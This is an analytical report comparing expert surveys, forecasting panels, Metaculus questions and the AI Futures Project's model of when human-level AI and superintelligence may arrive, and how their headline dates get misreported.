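A third possibility is that most respondents have no settled belief to report. The small share who had thought extensively about the subject supports this, as does the factor of two between the question types. But shallow beliefs alone would make the answers scatter, and FAOL has come out later than HLMI in all four rounds, so something about the questions must push people in a consistent direction. Most likely, the list of jobs and the word "occupation" direct attention to the hardest cases, and people without a firm view are easily swayed by this. If so, the gap should be smaller among people who have thought a lot about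 timelines, which AI Impacts could check by surveying more of them.

Adamczewski notes that, with effects this large, one could reasonably call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

### What respondents said about superintelligence

AI Impacts asks how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Like Müller and Bostrom, it does not ask for a date for superintelligence. The median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty in both 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the thirty-year median was 50%.

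These numbers are close to those from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although AI Impacts starts from a more capable machine and requires it to far surpass humans in all professions instead of most. Both surveys suggest that active AI researchers think superintelligence is unlikely within two years of human-level AI, but has a roughly even or slightly better chance of arriving within a generation.

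Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. On a separate question, respondents gave a median 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

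Combining the steps as before, and taking the pooled 2023 forecast for HLMI, gives

0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30,

so these answers guarantee only a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077, thirty years after 2047. HLMI that arrives between 2047 and 2077 would add something. With straight lines between the known points, it adds about five percentage points.

The calculation doesn't produce a median date without further guesses. The pooled forecast for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, and multiplying that by the 60% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years gives at least a 48% chance of superintelligence by 2140. The chance could be much higher, because many of the respondents who doubted that superintelligence would follow within thirty years may expect it within fifty, but AI Impacts didn't ask about that. Giving 2047 as the year in which researchers expect superintelligence leaves out the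 step from HLMI to superintelligence and nearly all the uncertainty in the survey.

### The reanalysis that gives 2073

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and merged the answers. Since 1,714 people had answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. He then took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

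| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from the merging. Adamczewski's other changes barely move the 50% year for each question. Taking the median instead of the mean does narrow the forecast, because a minority with extreme views affects a median much less. The clearest example is the mean forecast for FAOL alone, which does not reach 80% until 2843 because so many people consider FAOL nearly impossible. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in the merging.

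The merged date of 2073 is a reasonable estimate if people hold one vague belief about when machines will outperform us at everything, and the two wordings bias their answers in opposite directions. If people really expect machines to master tasks decades before whole jobs, 2073 is not the date of either event. The date also depends on the choice to weight the two wordings equally. Without the resampling, HLMI would have supplied 69% of the answers and the merged date would have been earlier. The result also doesn't describe what researchers thought a year later. By December 2024, the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier and the date for FAOL had moved 18 years earlier.

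The reanalysis shows how widely respondents disagreed about full automation by 2048. A quarter of them gave it a 1% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The narrow band around the pooled forecast in the original paper's charts is a confidence interval for the *average*, and it is narrow because the sample is large. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

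### How 2047 became the experts' date

The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2047 for HLMI in one sentence and 2116 for FAOL in the next. To find out which date people repeated, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Thirteen gave neither date. Six, including work on law, real interest rates and the philosophy of catastrophic risk, gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The imbalance is striking, but seven articles are too few for a reliable percentage, and they are academic papers rather than news stories.

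HLMI has some advantages as a headline. It comes first in the paper, more respondents answered the question about it, and its name sounds like the AGI readers have already heard of. An expected breakthrough in 2047 is also a better story than one in 2116, which no adult reader will live to see. A writer who wanted to reassure people could have used 2116 with equal justification. Adamczewski argues that presenting the results separately lets readers pick whichever suits them.

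AI Impacts was more careful in its public summary of the 2023 results. It wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades, a range that covers both questions, and added that the two "got very different answers". This is accurate but gives journalists no single year to print. Portfolio followed a common pattern in covering the fourth round. It reported that the date for HLMI had fallen from 2061 to 2042, and in a later paragraph that the question about occupations gave 2098.

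For the 2023 results, Adamczewski recommends that writers give two points instead of only the 50% year: full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but will probably be feasible (80%) by 2103. With more space, he would add how widely the experts disagree. For a simpler summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* endorses his report as a guide to presenting experts' estimates, and AI Impacts plans to use the report's code in later rounds of the survey.

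The two-point version is clearly better than "2047", but its shortest form leaves out the percentages. Many readers would then take 2048 as the earliest plausible date, when the forecast gives a one-in-five chance that the milestone is reached before then. Someone who remembers the old headline could think the new one confirms it, although 2047 was the year by which one milestone was 50% likely and 2048 is the year by which the merged milestone is 20% likely. A writer can also give both original dates, saying that researchers expected an even chance by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about occupations. That version needs no merging and shows how much the date depends on the question.

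### A different survey in the news in late 2026

Sandle (2026) reported in November, in the Digital Journal news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The figure matches a poll by the online publication Cybernews. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% in that poll wanted to slow development and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sandle's figure almost certainly did not come from the AI Impacts survey, in whose fourth round only 34% preferred slower progress.

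Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

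Cybernews also asked directly about superintelligence, which it defined as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About six respondents (5.9%) thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. The poll had far fewer respondents than any AI Impacts round and used a weaker definition of human-level AI, so its early dates for AGI are not evidence that researchers have moved their HLMI forecasts earlier since December 2024.

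## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and Metaculus

AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each round of its survey, so its dates can change just because different people answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in June 2025. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance of arriving by 2050. The 80% is easy to leave out when repeating this forecast.

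Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives a much earlier date for AGI. It also collects forecasts of how long it will take to get from an early form of AGI to superintelligence.

### Who answers LEAP's questions

The institute looks for experts policymakers would be likely to consult: computer scientists who work on AI, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. It compiled lists of about 4,000 such people from citation counts, conference papers, company staff and think tanks (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Of these, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Others, including people whom invitees had recommended, brought the total to 339.

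The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Another 1,400 panelists are members of the American public, most of whom took an active part in the institute's earlier studies.

Panelists get five or six questions each month. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, so their answers are probably more considered than those in a typical one-off survey.

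People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the results barely changed. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that the institute recorded. If people accepted the invitation because they expect AI to matter a great deal, the panel could still overrepresent that view.

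### An 80% chance, and then 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8), from 20 April to 11 May 2026. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, since that many completed both this survey and the first. An earlier round, described in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

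Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI that panelists had to use. It is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

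A system could meet this definition without matching the best people in any field, so it need not be a superintelligence. The definition also excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, whereas AI Impacts' HLMI must do every task more cheaply than human workers.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. A vote lets the institute settle the question without judging for itself whether AGI exists, but the vote could come after AGI arrives. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks colleagues will argue about it for three years should answer 2048.

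The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. The dates that followed were conditional on its happening, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The same multiplication works for the other dates.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

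The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is 40%.

These numbers are approximate because they come from multiplying a group's medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100, and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 50%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 50%. The error disappears if the experts most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. That seems likely to be roughly true,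 so 40% is probably close.

One of the institute's subheadings states that a majority of experts think AGI will come this century and that their median date is 2050, without noting that the date assumes AGI does arrive this century. The text below it includes this condition. A footnote in the same post describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is closer to superintelligence than the definition in the question.

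In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone could grade a forecast of "AGI 2027" without a definition. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, which defines AGI first, but the post's summary gives LEAP's median as 2050 without the 80%. Even a writer who cares about precise forecasts can drop the condition when shortening the result to one line. "A 40% chance by 2050" is just as short and doesn't need the condition.

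### How the first report became a story about superintelligence

LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, covered three surveys. Their questions were about more specific matters than the arrival of superintelligence, including:

- AI's scores on a difficult mathematics test, and whether it would help to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems;
- the share of taxi trips in self-driving cars, of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, and of electricity used by AI;
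- employment, investment, and how many people would use AI at work or for companionship;
- which of three scenarios would best describe AI progress by the end of 2030.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly compare these forecasts with company leaders' predictions. Yet they wrote in their abstract that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about "imminent artificial superintelligence".

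Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said that superintelligent AI would take much longer than tech leaders had promised. Its main evidence was that experts gave the leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". This number came from the question about scenarios, and Gizmodo connected it to superintelligence by saying that the "rapid" scenario closely resembles what Silicon Valley means by the term.

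The rapid scenario partly resembles superintelligence. In it, AI can compete with the best human minds and surpass them, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and shorten years of research to months or less. But it does not have to be much better than the best people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would. In other ways the scenario demands more than superintelligence does, since it includes robots that can fix the plumbing in any home faster than most people.

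The scenarios also stop at the end of 2030, so an expert who expected superintelligence in 2032 could have rejected the rapid scenario. If the 23% were a probability, it would mean that experts saw almost a one-in-four chance of AI surpassing the best human minds within about five years. The same figure could have supported an alarming headline, as could the result of Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows.

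There is better support for the narrower claim that LEAP's experts expected slower progress up to 2030 than company leaders did. For example, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The experts may have been wrong, though. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts and especially superforecasters had underestimated recent progress.

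### Was the 23% a probability?

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI progress. It did not ask for the probability of rapid progress. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The original report presented these percentages as the chances of the scenarios.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why a share of votes is not the same as a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid"; if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The average expected share is

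0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%.

The best answer is 26% if the institute penalizes the square of the error, as titotal says it does. If it penalized the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. The expert has no good reason to answer 20% under either rule.

Probably few panelists worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some panelists may have given a probability and others a share of votes, and nobody can now tell which kind of answer each person gave.

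The institute accepted the criticism of its wording. By early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same correction in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. But it defended the design, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, said the criticism didn't have a large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it.

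That defence is fair for the report as a whole, but its scenario question was the closest it came to a question about superintelligence, and Gizmodo's story depended on that question. titotal suggested asking people directly how likely they think each scenario is, then asking separately how the panel will vote. The institute could score the second answer and learn what people believe from the first.

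Wave 8 avoids part of the problem. It also relies on a vote, but panelists estimate the *probability* that a majority will agree AGI exists, so they don't have to guess what share will agree. They still have to consider whether their colleagues will recognize AGI when it arrives.

A second criticism, made by Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, was that even the "slow" scenario includes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The question had no option for stagnation, and Bouchard thought that making so much progress the minimum might lead people to expect more progress.

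A co-author of the report replied that respondents had to choose the *best* match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. He thought the panelists understood this. Bouchard answered that this instruction doesn't stop the scenarios from influencing people's expectations, and that only a comparison with a differently worded version could show how large the effect was. Bouchard's point seems right, and the institute says it is running framing tests within LEAP.

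The exchange also showed how differently people read the description of the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. According to the report's author, some respondents thought AI had already reached them in 2025.

### Metaculus and its checklists

Metaculus uses tests instead of votes. Each of its two AGI questions has a different list of tests that a single AI system must pass. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

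The stronger question is about the first "general AI" system. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also answer questions across many academic subjects, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

Checklists are easier to judge than a broad definition, but the date may depend on a test that has little to do with why people care about AGI. A system could transform office work and still not meet the stronger question's criteria because it can't build a model car. It could also fail to qualify by a given date because nobody had tried to run one of the tests.

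The medians show how forecasts on the two questions have changed. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The date for the stronger milestone moved about eight years earlier, which cut the gap between the two milestones from twelve years to four. The date for the weaker milestone ended up almost where it started, so the expected wait fell from about six years to two only because time had passed.

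TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the "median expert estimate" fell from the 2060s to 2033 by early 2026. But the 2033 figure is the Metaculus median, and Metaculus forecasters are not a panel of experts. A few months later, LEAP's experts gave 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The article also says that in 2020 the Metaculus community expected AGI around 2070. If so, 30 years of the 37-year shift had happened by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

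Another Metaculus question is about how much time will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Superintelligence here means AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. This is a lower standard than being *much* better than the best humans, although it also covers physical tasks. The period starts at the easier of the two AGI milestones, so it is not the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to go very quickly from human level to superintelligence might still predict a long gap, because most of the progress towards human level could come after weakly general AI. One AI safety researcher declined to give his own median because he suspected it might depend on the details of the definitions.

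### The same questions put to different people

Before LEAP, the institute compared experts with superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Participants forecast when "advanced AI" would exist, using a checklist that combined tests from both Metaculus questions. The checklist was harder to satisfy than the weaker question but easier than the stronger one. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster answered 2060 and the median expert 2046.

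Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain the 14-year difference. The nine respondents who specialized in AI also gave 2046. Four years later, the gap in LEAP was three years, and this time superforecasters gave the earlier date. LEAP's different respondents and definition may explain some of that change, but superforecasters seem to have moved towards earlier dates.

The XPT also showed that a single group's answer can depend heavily on the milestone. After the tournament, the institute asked how likely it was that, by 2070, cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully or would transform the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster said 13%. The superforecasters who answered this follow-up had given advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, so most of them must have thought that AI could pass the checklist long before it could replace human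 workers.

The superforecasters' answers weren't fully consistent either. About 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within the next 50 years (by 2072). The two-year difference in deadlines is unlikely to explain the gap. People may agree with a statement more readily than they assign it a probability.

In February 2026, organizers surveyed people connected with the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, and 59 respondents allowed their answers to be shared. The middle half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the equivalent range for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

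| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Advanced AI (checklist) | 2060 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Advanced AI (checklist) | 2046 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2032–2037 (middle half) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI (panel vote) | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
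| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | General AI (checklist) | October 2032 |

The safety leaders' dates were close together, but a typical respondent was still uncertain. The middle half of their *25%* dates ran from about 2028 to 2032, so a typical respondent thought AGI had a one-in-four chance of arriving several years before the median. Their agreement may also partly reflect who was invited. People who expect dangerous AI soon have a stronger reason to work on AI safety, and those who work on it spend much of their time with others who share that view. But they have probably also thought about the question far more than most AI researchers, which is a reason to take their dates seriously.

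LEAP's experts gave a later overall date for AGI than AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, although HLMI is in most respects the harder milestone. The format of the questions may be part of the reason. LEAP asked separately whether AGI would arrive this century at all, which prompts people to consider that it might not, and its detailed definition leaves less room to imagine something easier. The groups also differ in profession. Nearly all of AI Impacts' respondents are AI researchers, while more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. But Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these professions in LEAP's first three surveys, which suggests that the wording matters more here than who answered.

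## How the AI Futures Project calculates its dates

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calculates its dates with a computer model of AI research, whereas LEAP and Metaculus pool the judgements of many people. The project publishes the model's assumptions so that readers can change one and see how far the date moves. In December 2025 the team postponed its dates by several years, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. By November it expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, the year in which the scenario is set.

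### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model follows a leading AI company as it automates its own research, starting with programming. The first milestone is an *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI that can do all of the company's coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as AI good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

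To estimate when this milestone will arrive, the team starts with measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length a model can manage is called its *time horizon*, and time horizons have been doubling every few months. The team guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need and calculates when the trend will reach it.

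The doubling time can change in the model, whereas a plain extrapolation assumes it is constant. Shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow progress, while AI that helps with research could speed it up. Each doubling may also be easier than the last. The team argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which steady doubling would never achieve. Users who disagree can switch this assumption off.

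A company with an Automated Coder can run experiments faster, but people still decide which ones are worth running. The team uses *research taste* to mean skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the company's human researchers obsolete. The time between the Automated Coder and the SAR depends on how good AI's taste is once coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments.

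After that the model simulates AI improving itself without human help, and tracks three more milestones:

- a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the distance between that person and the median researcher;
- a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

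The pace now depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The team expresses this as a ratio, *b*, which is the time AI takes to double its contribution to research speed divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only taste is improving. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *b* = 0.7, about the value in the model behind *AI 2027*, the next takes 4.2 months and the first five take 17 months in total. With *b* = 1.2, the median in the December model, the first five take 45 months.

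In 38% of the December simulations, *b* was below 1, so each doubling came faster than the last. Superintelligence can still arrive quickly when *b* is above 1, because the company's computing power also grows in the full model.

### What the team measures and what it judges

The team says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Data exist for time horizons, which METR measures, and for past growth in computing power. The team had indirect evidence for how fast AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. It relied on judgement for the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs and for how much easier doublings get.

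The model mainly simulates AI's ability to do AI research. To date TED-AI and superintelligence, the team must also estimate how that ability converts into general ability, and it calls this conversion "very rough". These dates are therefore less well supported than those for automated coding.

Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output. With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but his overall forecast was mid-2032. He added time because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out possible shortages of training data. He also raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he intuitively expected an earlier date, and widened the range on both sides.

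Changes to the model can shift the forecast more than news about AI does. With median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder. The December model gave December 2031. The team attributes about two of the five added years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. The old model left out the growing difficulty of software research and contained a bug. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each account for about a year.

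### How far one assumption moves the date

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the required horizon. If the doubling time is constant,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

An example calculation starts in December 2025 with a current horizon of 27 minutes, which METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at an 80% success rate, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the time, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years, which is 360,000 minutes at 2,000 working hours a year. That is about 13,300 times the current horizon, or 13.7 doublings. At the team's median doubling time of 5.5 months, those doublings would take 75 months, which gives a date of March 2032.

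In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year because a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months, while Lifland chose four and a half months. The table shows how Kokotajlo's changes affect the simplified calculation.

| Doubling time | Three years required | One year required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | March 2032 | Mid-2031 | 9 months |
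| 4 months | Mid-2030 | December 2029 | 6 months |

Cutting the required time horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, whatever the starting horizon, and makes the date six to nine months earlier. The shorter doubling time makes it at least 18 months earlier. Together, the two changes make it 27 months earlier.

Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than those in the table because he expects doublings to get easier. In December, when he assumed a constant doubling time, his model gave 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time was four months. The 2030 date agrees with the table.

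Nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether it would be one month or 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, but if horizons keep doubling every four months, the dates for reaching them are only about three and a half years apart. The date therefore depends fairly little on the required horizon but heavily on whether the doubling continues.

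The forecast dates also depend on which tasks are used to measure AI's progress. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The horizons on the easily checked tasks and the company tasks are therefore five or six doublings apart. If each doubling takes four months, an extrapolation from the company tasks would reach any given horizon about two years later than one from the easily checked tasks.

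### Coding uplift and revenue as further anchors

By August 2026 the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two ways to date that milestone and combined the three using weights that each author chose.

The method they liked best uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the team extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

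log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months.

This gives a date of May 2028, counting from August 2026. The starting value is very uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. The Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2, or in September 2027 with a value of 4.

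The other new anchor is revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. The team extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on things such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers.

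Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it may seem, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously influenced their choices.

The team also measures actual progress against its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

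The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. The reply answers part of the objection, since revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but revenue is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

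### The medians from April 2025 to November 2026

The table gives each forecaster's overall median after any adjustments to the model. Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 | AC: mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 | – |
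| August 2026 | AC: November 2027; SAR: end of 2028 | AC: January 2030; SAR: about 2030 | AC: January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 |

The milestone changes from row to row, so the table understates the last revision. In August Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2027, but in November he expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher by late 2027. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

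Since August, the AI Futures Project has also assumed in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, and some assumed that nobody would. This clarification could account for a small part of the change in the forecasts between April and August.

The medians also don't show how much the forecasters differ in confidence. In August Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070, so their 90% dates were about forty years apart, although their medians differed by only about two.

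### METR's report and the move to 2027

METR released its report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. The nonprofit's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement.

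METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

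METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It gave little weight to the employees' own estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff thought the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that they had put little effort into answering informal polls, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

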